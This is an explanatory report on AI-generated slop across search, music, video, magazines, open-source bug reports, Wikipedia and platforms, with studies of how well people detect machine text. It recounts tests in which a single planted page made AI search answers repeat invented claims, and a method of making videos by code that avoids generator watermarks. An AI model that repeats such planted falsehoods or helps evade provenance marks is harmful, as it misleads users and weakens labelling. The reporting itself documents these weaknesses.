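AI answer systems such as Google's AI Overviews search the web and pass some of the pages to a language model, which writes a summary with links. The reader gets a page's claims without the clues that might have raised doubts, such as an unfamiliar site or a page covered in advertisements.

Ray first noticed the problem by accident in 2025, when the AI search engine Perplexity returned an answer about a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update", which Google had never made. The answer cited two blogs by marketing agencies, both apparently machine-written. Ray's theory is that a model generates a false detail, automated sites copy it, and the copies then serve as sources for further answers.

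In January 2026, as a test, Ray published an AI-generated article on a personal blog about a Google update that hadn't happened, including the detail that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real. When Ray asked about the pizza, AI Overviews repeated that detail too and linked it to Google's real trouble over pizza answers in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story but noted that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after it began to spread through news feeds and sites that copy other sites.

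Ray's blog was well known among search specialists, which could have given the article an advantage. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes a similar test on a personal site with few visitors. Germain made up a ranking of technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with Germain in first place. Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated it within a day, while Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not.

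These tests show that a single page can be enough to put a false claim into an AI answer, but not how often this happens to ordinary users. Ray and Germain knew what to ask, and chose subjects on which no other page could contradict them. Google made the same point to the BBC and said it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for such queries. A model wrote Ray's article, but a false article written by hand would presumably have worked as well. Models make this kind of accident more common because they produce text so easily that it fills many more data voids.

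Larger studies count sources instead of planting them. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search services. Of the 19,154 cited pages they could read, Pangram classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Microsoft's Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. These differences suggest that developers can reduce the share.

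The machine-written sources came mostly from obscure sites. The 25 most cited sites, led by Wikipedia, supplied 24% of all citations but only 3% of the AI-generated pages. More than half of the sites appeared just once. This fits the data-void explanation, in which a service that needs a source for an unusual point has to look beyond the sites it normally relies on.

Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the AI-generated pages were wrong or made the answers worse. Some were on a US government archive of medical papers, where the flagged text may be a scientist's own research, polished with a chatbot. But Pangram labeled as human about three in ten articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, so the true share of AI-generated sources could be higher. Graphite's figure for ChatGPT and Perplexity was 18%, but it counted only articles, not the encyclopedias and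 government pages that these services often cite.

Ray reports that AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time in a New York Times test. Of the correct answers, 56% linked to pages that didn't fully support them, up from 37% with an earlier model. Ray calculates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, but this assumes that every one of its five trillion searches a year produces an AI Overview. We also don't know how many of the errors came from slop, since a model can misread a good page.

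Graphite has simulated Ray's loop, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026). Graphite's researchers asked AI questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best, turned the answers into articles, and used those articles as sources for the next round. The range of answers began to shift. Axios notes that Graphite has a stake in AI search and that the simulation doesn't show that real AI search is collapsing. The effect on the web would depend on how often AI services kept citing the original pages, much as model collapse depends on whether developers keep human text in their training data.

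In May 2026 Google changed its documentation to state that its spam rules also cover AI answers in search, PPC Land reports. Mass-producing pages to get a product into AI Overviews now clearly breaks the same rule as mass-producing them to rank in search results. The change clarified the rules but didn't add any new way of catching violations.

### Uploads and plays in music

Music allows a comparison that text doesn't, because one company can count both uploads and plays. In April 2026 the French streaming service Deezer said it received about 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of all uploads. The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that these tracks got only 1% to 3% of plays. Deezer judged most of those plays fraudulent, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026), so human listening must be lower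 still.

Streaming fraud helps explain why there are so many uploads. Many streaming services divide their revenue according to each artist's share of plays, so someone who uploads thousands of tracks and has bots play them can earn money without any listeners. Deezer refuses to pay for plays it considers fraudulent.

The gap shows that a huge supply doesn't guarantee an audience, which supports the argument that demand limits the harm from cheap content. It doesn't show that listeners reject AI music when they come across it. We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) reports that Deezer keeps the tracks it identifies out of its recommendations and playlists, so most listeners never encounter them. On Spotify, some AI-generated bands have drawn millions of plays without listeners being told how the music was made. The Deezer figures also compare new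 uploads with plays of the whole catalogue, and most plays go to older songs.

Search differs from music in ways that favour slop. Listeners often ask for a song or an artist by name, while someone with a leaking tap asks a question and takes whichever page comes up. That person has used the page, and perhaps earned its owner some advertising money, before finding out whether it is any good. We therefore can't use Deezer's figures to estimate what share of search visits goes to machine-written pages. Researchers would need a reliable detector and the click records that Google and Microsoft hold.

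## Cases: who makes slop, who has to clear it away, and what platforms have done

Reports on individual operations show who publishes slop and what it earns them, which counts of pages, posts and plays don't. Some of these reports are detailed because the operators explain their methods on YouTube. But journalists and researchers mostly write about operations that grew large or caused trouble, so these cases can't show how common slop operations are or what a typical one earns.

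### Invented doctors

Some producers work alone. MPR News (2025) interviewed one, Garilao, who spent an hour or two on each video, using ChatGPT to draw the characters and other AI software to animate them. YouTube shares its advertising income with channel owners, and Garilao's share in May 2025 was $9,000, more than a year's pay in the kind of job Garilao expected after graduating.

The supplement brand Rosabella worked on a larger scale, through creators who earned commissions on sales. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* describes how they posted videos with links to its products in TikTok's shop. One of them, Harry Chang from New Zealand, copied the script of another account's video about liver health and changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the remedy. He then used tools including Google's video model Veo 3 to generate footage of a woman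 speaking on a stage and another pointing up at her, and added an artificial voice. To reach customers aged 50, he recommended a speaker who looked 50.

The video got 1.3 million views on TikTok, and Chang says it earned $67,420. That would be about $52 per thousand views, roughly ten times the advertising rate assumed earlier for articles. Rosabella's founder, Luca Washenko, said the company had paid creators more than $400,000 in one month. Both made these claims in videos aimed at would-be creators, so the sums may be inflated. The number of videos is easier to confirm, since 404 Media readily found hundreds more Rosabella videos on TikTok. The company also advertised for an editor who could make ten AI videos a day.

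In February 2026 Humann, a competing supplement company, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, alleging that nearly all the doctors in the videos were AI-generated and that the medical claims were unfounded. Humann also alleged that Rosabella had coached the creators in a private chat group. Ambrosia responded that Humann had not shown how Ambrosia was responsible for other people's posts. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts to promote its products.

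Several of the YouTube tutorials disappeared after 404 Media asked about them, but most of the TikTok videos in the lawsuit stayed online. Separately, the US Food and Drug Administration had recalled Rosabella products over drug-resistant salmonella.

Chang's script came from someone else's video, so AI mainly replaced the actors, film crew and voice. Fake doctors sold supplements long before AI, but one person can now try out dozens of fake doctors in a week.

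### News channels and political accounts

In March 2026 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online manipulation, reported on a network of 26 YouTube channels that had names resembling those of news outlets and published political videos in English and Russian. According to DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), the channels shared nearly identical videos and changed topics at the same time, and eight of them stopped posting and later resumed together. The channels averaged about 75 million views each, although some were far bigger than others.

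DFRLab concluded that the operators wanted views and used war coverage to get them. The videos could still have misled people, but the view count doesn't show how many viewers believed them or watched to the end.

Apparent propaganda can also turn out to be advertising. 404 Media found TikTok accounts posting slideshows about North Korea, with AI-generated cover images, that all promoted an anti-ageing supplement. TikTok deleted the first account that 404 Media reported. A few days later the reporter found another, which had a post with more than 3 million views.

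Reported audiences for operations with clear political aims have been much smaller. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. One Russian group used them to write short political comments in Russian and English, which it posted on Telegram. OpenAI rated each operation's influence from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2, the rating for operations that post on several platforms but don't spread among real users. OpenAI could see only operations that used its own models, and it has an interest in finding that its models made little difference. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

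*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a much larger study, examined 734,173 coordinated accounts that posted in Chinese on the Japanese-language part of X. About one in 2,600 of their posts (0.038%) made a political claim. Most of the rest were commercial, and the activity rose and fell with changes in X's payments to users. The accounts relied on crude automation and showed little sign of sophisticated AI, although researchers had expected generative AI to make such networks more convincing. Other users hardly responded to the accounts.

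By the time of the study, X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts, including every account that posted mainly political claims. X clearly catches this kind of network, but the study is weak evidence about better-disguised ones. Researchers have more trouble recognizing accounts as coordinated when they write varied posts on irregular schedules, as a language model would allow.

### Clarkesworld

Neil Clarke has edited Clarkesworld, a monthly science fiction magazine, since 2006. Anyone may submit a story, and the magazine normally received about 1,100 a month, according to Quartz. It paid 12 cents a word (Willison, 2023), or $600 for a 5,000-word story.

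The magazine *Clarkesworld* used to catch about ten plagiarized stories a month. *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) describes how spam grew slowly from the start of the pandemic and then shot up. After ChatGPT's release, the editor, Neil Clarke, had to ban about 100 people in January 2023 and more than 500 in February before the month was over. By 20 February, Good e-Reader reports, the magazine had received 700 stories by people and 500 by machines that month, and Clarke closed submissions.

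Clarke blamed people from outside science fiction who had followed "side hustle" advice about making easy money with ChatGPT. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) quotes Clarke's reasons for rejecting the obvious remedies. Detectors were unreliable, a reading fee would shut out too many genuine writers, and the magazine couldn't handle paper submissions. The stories were easy to reject, and Clarke told CNN they were some of the worst the magazine had received. But somebody had to open each one, which Clarke said "almost doubled our workload", according to Slashdot's *Workers Complain AI is Actually Increasing the 'Intensity' of Their Work*.

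Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023 with a filter he designed. It doesn't reject suspicious stories but moves them to a separate queue that only Clarke reads, so that the other readers can get on with the rest. Clarke bans an author only when he is certain that a machine wrote the story or that the author plagiarized it. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and checks the author's later submissions more closely. A human author whose story is wrongly flagged waits longer for an answer, from a few hours to a couple of weeks. The magazine has since got through worse waves than the one that made it close submissions, and Clarke has banned thousands of people.

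Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, an average of 1,233 a month, or about 130 a month more than in 2024. The total leaves out stories that led to a ban but includes those he only suspected were machine-written. Suspected stories also rose by about 130 a month, so they account for the whole increase. Clarke can't confirm his suspicions, but he has noticed a change in who sends these stories. The early waves were fully machine-written and came from outside the United States, while the newer stories are partly machine-written and come mostly from Americans.

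Readers of the magazine probably noticed little, as Clarke accepted slightly more stories in 2025 than in 2024. But he lost time and had to put off projects, such as short submission periods for languages other than English. Wildhouse Publishing (2026), a small press, recalls that The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction closed its online submissions a few months after Clarkesworld did, and that many others followed. Some editors turned to writers they already trusted, as buyers do in a market for lemons. This is hard on anyone trying to publish a first story.

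### curl

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Chatbots let people with no knowledge of the code write long, professional-looking reports about flaws that didn't exist, sometimes in functions that didn't exist either.

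Seven people handle curl's security reports. Stenberg writes on his blog that each report occupied three or four of them for between half an hour and three hours each, so a worthless one could use up 1.5 to 12 hours of expert work. In his talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, he says that by the end fewer than one report in twenty was useful.

Stenberg first tried to discourage bad reports without ending the payments. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, recounts what happened:

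- He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it.
- He banned people who sent in machine-written reports, but they could open a new account the next day.
- He shamed them in public, which helped a little.

The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. Within a couple of months the slop had almost stopped, but the number of reports kept growing. In *ignore the slop* and other posts on his blog, Stenberg describes receiving more than one report a day in 2026, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. All of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI. About 15% or 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before the slop, and many others described ordinary bugs. Stenberg no longer calls these reports slop because they are usually correct, although far too long.

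The bounty ended at about the same time as AI models improved. Ending the payments could explain why people stopped sending bad reports, but not why they sent more good ones. Better models could explain both. Stenberg asked other open-source projects whether they saw the same change, and more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, which also suggests that the models mattered more than the bounty.

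A correct report takes more work to handle than a false one, because someone has to confirm the flaw, write a repair, find out which versions it affects and publish a warning. Halfway through one release cycle in spring 2026, the team had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities, though it has rated no vulnerability in recent years above medium severity. Stenberg, who normally works about 50 hours a week on curl, was working more, and wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The moderator's problem, that writing takes less time than checking, therefore remained even after the writing improved.

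The link-sharing site Digg had far less time to adapt. When it opened a test version of its new site, spammers arrived within hours because Google still treated links from Digg as a sign of quality. In March 2026 Digg closed its app and laid off staff, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*. Its chief executive blamed bots. This is the company's own explanation for a business failure, and other relaunched sites have failed without bots, but the spammers' quick arrival fits what Clarke and Stenberg describe.

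### Wikipedia and Stack Exchange

Volunteer editors of English Wikipedia considered banning machine-written text in 2023 but decided a ban would be too harsh, since some editors found the tools useful. That year, some volunteers set up a group, AI Cleanup, to find and repair bad machine-written passages. One article reviewer later complained of a non-stop flood of "horrendous drafts", and others found invented references that took a long time to fix.

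In August 2025 Wikipedia's volunteers agreed that editors could nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week of discussion. A typical reason is a leftover phrase in which a chatbot addresses its user. In March 2026 they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to correct their own prose and translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages.

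Software now helps enforce Wikipedia's rules. Since December 2025 a filter has logged edits that look machine-written, and since September 2026 another has looked for citations that a chatbot may have supplied. Also in September, the site began warning people who paste in text that contains hidden traces of a chatbot. These tools catch careless users more easily than careful ones. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid".

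Wikipedia's editors have also stopped the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, from adding machine-written text. The foundation began testing AI-written article summaries in June 2025 and halted the test that month after editors objected.

Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, is one of the few places where the effect of such bans has been measured. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) compared communities that banned AI answers with others, from ChatGPT's release until April 2023. It counted an answer as machine-written if a detector rated the likelihood above 90%. Communities with a ban had significantly less machine-written text afterwards, but still had some. The detector suits the period because it was built for ChatGPT and earlier models, but it can't distinguish people who stopped using ChatGPT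 from people who started disguising its output, so some of the drop may come from disguised answers.

### LinkedIn's reporting button

LinkedIn spent years adding AI writing tools to its site. Then, in May 2026, it announced measures against generic AI posts, the automation tools that produce them, and attention-seeking videos, as Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports. It also removed the writing assistant from the box where people write posts.

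On 30 July LinkedIn added a menu option for marking a post as "seems like AI slop". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, quotes LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, as saying that slop is hard to define and that the clicks help the company tune its software. LinkedIn also replaced a tool that rewrote people's posts with one that only proofreads them. Srinivasan also said that many people use AI to refine their own thoughts and that this isn't always bad.

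According to Rogelberg, more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, a small share of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users. LinkedIn also said that members were seeing 40% less slop than a few weeks earlier. But its own software decides what counts as slop, and presumably also which posts to show less often. If so, posts that the software fails to recognize stay in people's feeds and aren't counted in the figure. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the company disputes detector companies' estimates. Outsiders therefore have no agreed starting level to measure the 40% against.

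### What removal figures leave out

Other platforms have published figures for removals, some of them enormous.

| Platform | Period | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 12 months | 75 million spam tracks removed, including bulk uploads and duplicates |
| A large video platform, probably YouTube | Six months | 130,000 channels closed |
| TikTok | January to March 2026 | More than 377,000 videos removed for breaking its AI rules |
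| LinkedIn | Summer 2026 | Hundreds of thousands of automated slop comments blocked each day |

None of these figures is given as a share of a total. To judge how well a platform is controlling slop, readers would need to know how much people uploaded, how much the platform missed, and how many people saw each post before it came down. A platform that removes twice as much slop as last year may have become stricter, or it may have received twice as much.

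The TikTok figure comes from 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. According to the same article, TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-made. Removals are tiny by comparison, but most AI-made videos break no rule, so the gap is weak evidence of how well TikTok enforces its rules.

If the roughly 100 million tracks on Spotify are those that remain, the 75 million it deleted made up at most about 43% of everything uploaded. The two figures are often compared as if Spotify had deleted most of its catalogue. Many of the deleted tracks were duplicates, which can be made without AI. Reports also disagree about the dates. Rogelberg writes that Spotify announced the figure in July 2026 for the previous 12 months, but in the Chinese summary the figure is for 2025.

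The video figure comes from *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, a 2026 paper by Google researchers Liu, Orten and colleagues. It describes a system that looks for groups of related accounts instead of judging videos one at a time. The system closed 50,000 such groups. Solaiman and colleagues had expected in 2019 that platforms would have to rely on signals of this kind. Outlook Respawn notes that Google hasn't confirmed that the platform is YouTube. If it is, these closures were a small share of the total, because Creator Handbook reports that YouTube closed 12 million channels in 2025. That rate gives 6 million closures in six months, and 130,000 is about 2% of that. The comparison is rough, since YouTube changed the way it counts closures during 2025.

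Outside checks on platforms are patchy. In November 2025 Kapwing, which sells AI video-editing software, listed the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers. By January 2026 YouTube had removed 16 of them, with a combined 4.7 billion views, according to The Express Tribune's *YouTube deletes 4.7 billion views worth of AI spam videos* (2026). That suggests the other 84 were still up. YouTube had also stopped paying one leading slop channel, which Kapwing estimated earned up to $4.25 million a year.

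YouTube's rules changed less than many creators thought. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its ban on earning money from "repetitious" content as a ban on "inauthentic" content, but PPC Land reports that the company added no new restrictions. 404 Media later spoke to people who make history videos, and none had noticed any effect on the machine-made videos competing with theirs. One of them, Pete Kelly, said a competitor could now finish in a day what used to take six months, with pictures that were often wrong.

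When platforms remove more, they also remove more by mistake. Southern, writing in Search Engine Journal, describes a channel that an automated system took down months after a human reviewer had cleared it. A system that looks for groups of accounts could put people who legitimately run many channels at particular risk. Substack has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July 2026 it introduced a detector built by Pangram, and some newsletter writers complained that it labelled their own work as AI-generated and left them to prove otherwise.

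### The same companies' AI tools

Paul Shovlin, an AI specialist at Ohio University, told the New York Times that slop at first raised engagement on many platforms but later became a burden, as users struggled to find anything good. Platforms earn money from the time people spend on them, so the early rise in engagement helps explain why companies promoted AI tools for years before acting against what people made with them.

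Google shows the conflict most clearly. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, called managing AI slop a priority for 2026, as Li and Banks note, but Google also makes Veo 3, the model that Chang used for the supplement video. PPC Land reports that Mohan expects AI tools to produce both good and bad videos and wants YouTube's software to promote the good ones. The YouTuber MoistCr1TiKaL replied that if people can make 30-second clips 40 times a day, YouTube will get slop. Clarke writes that for more than a month in spring 2025, Google showed Americans an AI search summary that described his magazine, Clarkesworld, as publishing AI-generated stories, which it has never done.

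Meta has gone furthest in promoting AI-made material. In July 2026 it released Muse Image, an image generator, and a preview of a video version. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the two tools would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on its platforms. Muse Image drew on public Instagram accounts for reference pictures, but Meta withdrew that feature after three days of protest. In the same month the company pledged support for a European code on labelling AI-made material. Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, but the restriction doesn't cover videos that people edit with Snapchat's own AI tools.

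Labels offer little protection against written slop. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which compares platforms' written rules, finds that some platforms identify AI-made images by invisible marks that the generators attach. Meta, for example, looks for marks from Google, OpenAI and Adobe. But text copied from a chatbot usually carries no such mark.

Video makers may already have found a way around the marks. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a method that spread after Anthropic released its model Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. A user asks the model for an explainer video, and the model writes a program that draws every frame. The method uses no video generator, so no generator attaches a mark. Tutorials and ready-made instructions appeared on all the large platforms within weeks. The platforms have published no figures for these videos, and the only evidence of how many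 there are comes from the impressions of people who work in the business.

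## Trust: what experiments show and what people say

Readers usually have to judge for themselves whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Most people do only slightly better than chance, though some heavy users of language models are very good at it. Warnings meant to help everyone else mostly make people more suspicious.

### Who can recognize machine-written text

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Of the 24 accuracy figures for text, only two were clearly higher than the 50% expected from guessing. Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a person or AI had written a narrative 66% of the time. In an experiment with 21 women, those who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

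"Clearly higher" was a demanding test because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of people judging, and several studies had fewer than ten. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy course identified the machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With two raters, the margin of error runs from about a third to 100%, so their result counts as inconclusive. The review is good evidence that most readers do poorly, but it could easily miss a minority who do well.

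Ordinary readers did slightly better in a study with more judgments. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, had 214 people judge 500 texts, half of them machine-written, in ten genres. The readers were right about 59% of the time, and practice barely helped. Two automatic detectors were right 88% of the time on the same texts.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a small group of people who could reliably recognize machine-written articles. They took 30 articles from American publications, had GPT-4o write 30 more with the same titles, and hired freelancers to judge all 60. Four freelancers who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine-written articles but also mistook 52% of the human-written ones for machine-written. They rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five others,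 who regularly used the models for writing or editing, caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%. Over five such batches, which included different models and attempts to disguise the text, the majority vote of these five was wrong about one of the 300 articles.

False accusations matter as much as missing machine-written text. If a quarter of the articles someone reads are machine-written, the four inexperienced readers would be right only about 27% of the time when they call an article machine-written, hardly better than picking articles at random. The five experienced readers would be right about 89% of the time.

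Inexperienced readers treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine. They also expected models to make more grammatical errors than people, when in fact models make fewer. Experienced readers knew which words the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", but this knowledge can go out of date. One of the five experienced readers caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a model that OpenAI released during the study. Nobody knows how well people who learned to spot text from 2024 models would do with text from models of late 2026.

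*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also reported high accuracy. Its 19 annotators correctly told human from machine text 87.6% of the time across nine languages. The study was looking for the upper limit of what people can do, so the figure is a poor guide to how well the average reader would do. The annotators could recognise the machine text because it was less concrete, less varied and weaker on cultural detail. Even so, they didn't always prefer the human version, particularly when they couldn't tell which was which.

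*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, also gathers results that are closer to chance. Across six experiments with 4,600 people, readers of short self-descriptions were right 50% to 52% of the time. Training raised accuracy on GPT-3's writing only to about 55%. With poems, readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. An Amazon customer who complains that a machine wrote a book may therefore have recognized the style or may be wrong, and the review alone doesn't show which.

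*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) is more hopeful about training, but notes that earlier studies differ in genre, language, model and readers all at once, so we can only guess why their results differ. Some studies are also poor tests. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news, but about 98% of their news items were machine-written, which left very few human ones for comparison. They also report 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people who each made at least five, but that would require at least 5,270 judgments.

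All these experiments probably overstate how often people notice machine-written text, because the researchers ask participants about it. Molnar, in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-written messages, such as an emailed apology. Most of those who got no information about the author, as in ordinary life, never suspected a machine.

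### The meta-analysis of false text

In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based group of more than 500 researchers, pooled the published experiments on how people judge AI-generated falsehoods. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, the meta-analysis combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. People rate AI-written falsehoods as more accurate and credible in newer studies than in older ones, but they have become more sceptical of AI-generated images.

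Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), conclude from this in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that text is a bigger threat than deepfakes, and that people now often find false machine-written text more believable than the truth. They think the figures may be too low, because most experiments used fixed passages, and a chatbot that answers back seems to be more persuasive.

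This trend is uncertain because it comes from comparing different experiments. The newer ones used better models, other topics and other participants, so the comparison can't separate a change in the text from a change in the readers. Participants also read what the experimenter gives them, so these experiments can't test Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that demand limits misinformation. Most of the participants lived in the United States or Western Europe.

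The panel found that giving people information in advance was the most consistently effective remedy. This could be a short explanation of how AI produces text, a reminder that it makes mistakes, or a prompt to think about accuracy. Such information lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a reader whose rating would have been in the middle moves down to about the 43rd percentile at the low end of that range and the 33rd at the high end.

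### More suspicion or better judgement

If people start to find false stories less credible, they may have got better at spotting them, or they may now believe less of everything. Researchers can distinguish between the two only if they test true stories as well. The table gives invented answers for a reader who judges ten false and ten true stories, first without a lesson and then with two possible results of a lesson.

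| Reader | False stories called false | True stories called false | Right answers out of 20 | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a lesson | 7 | 3 | 14 | 1.05 |
| More suspicious | 8 | 4 | 14 | 1.09 |
| Better judgement | 8 | 2 | 16 | 1.68 |

Both lessons help the reader to reject one more false story, so an experiment with only false stories would rate them equally. But the suspicious reader has also rejected one more true story and gets no more answers right. Psychologists measure the difference with *d*′ ("d-prime"):

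*d*′ = *z*(share of false stories called false) − *z*(share of true stories called false)

The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(80%) is 0.84. A reader who can't tell true from false has a *d*′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious they are.

Outside experiments, far fewer than half of news stories are false. If 50 of every 1,000 stories are misinformation, the top of the range that Acerbi and colleagues found, the suspicious reader in the table rejects five more false stories than before and 95 more true ones.

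In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. They showed one group a two-minute video in which someone uses ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group saw the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. A third group saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether each event had happened. Four of the items were genuine, and four were false and made with AI.

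The Putin video made people more likely to call news false, whether it was or not. Their odds of doing so were 1.16 times those of the group without a video, equivalent to a rise from 52% of items to about 56%. They didn't get better at telling true news from false. The average *d*′, which measures this ability, was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the Putin video, a difference well within chance. The average across all participants was 0.15, roughly what a reader would score by calling 56% of false items and 50% of true ones false.

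The participants' written comments are consistent with this result. Most of those who saw the Putin video said that it scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". The video about potato cars had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two videos' effects wasn't significant either. So just learning what the tools can do may be enough to raise some doubt.

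The evidence that suspicion rose is weaker than the evidence that discernment didn't change. Tulin and colleagues also scored each person's general leaning towards "true" or "false", and on that score the three groups didn't differ significantly. The significant rise in suspicion comes from a calculation that treats some 7,200 answers as independent, although each person gave eight of them and someone who doubts one item will probably doubt others. Treating such answers as independent usually makes a result look more certain than it is. The researchers had also picked news items that were neither obviously true nor obviously false, so even a good lesson could do little to help people tell them apart.

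The video also gave no advice on how to spot a fake. It was a warning like those on news programmes, so the result doesn't show that teaching people to spot fakes is useless. But the video is similar to a measure the IPIE's scientists recommend, a brief explanation of how AI generates content. The result shows why their figure for reduced credibility isn't enough to justify recommending that measure.

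Older work found a similar pattern for authorship. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which warning people that a machine might have written a text lowered their trust but didn't help them recognize machine text. These experiments suggest that people can quickly learn the scepticism Hugh Zhang hoped for in 2019, but that they also become sceptical of genuine news.

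### Warnings and corrections

Distrusting AI in general doesn't seem to protect people from a particular false claim. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,223 people in all, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Participants read a misleading AI-written article, and it influenced their later reasoning whether it was attributed to a person or a machine.

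A warning shown beforehand lowered trust in AI-generated information, as intended, but the article influenced people who had seen the warning about as much as those who hadn't. The short disclaimer on many AI products, that the information may be misleading, had no effect either. Debunking, which means explaining afterward what the article had got wrong, reduced the article's influence, but only the warning and the debunking together removed it completely.

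This is hard to reconcile with the IPIE's preference for acting in advance. The two may be measuring different things, since people can rate an article as less credible and still use its content in their reasoning. If so, experiments that collect only credibility ratings overstate the effect of a warning.

Debunking an article, like moderating it, takes longer than generating it did, and the correction also has to reach the people who read it. A warning takes the same effort however many articles there are. So although debunking works best per article, it is the hardest remedy to apply to slop, except for the few false claims that reach a large audience.

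### Labels

A third option is to label text "AI-generated", which platforms and governments like because it leaves the decision to the reader. Experiments have produced conflicting results about how these labels affect readers' judgments of text.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether people or AI had written them. Participants took the label to mean that a machine had done the whole job, not that the headline was false.

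Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, got a different result with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a persuasive AI-written message on a policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. But the labels made no significant difference to how much the message changed people's views, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it.

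One possible reason is that a headline gives readers little to judge by except its source, while an argued message gives them reasons to weigh. Nobody has tested this directly. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) falls between the two. Labels made people rate text as less accurate but had limited effects on anything else, with no significant difference between one-sided and balanced texts.

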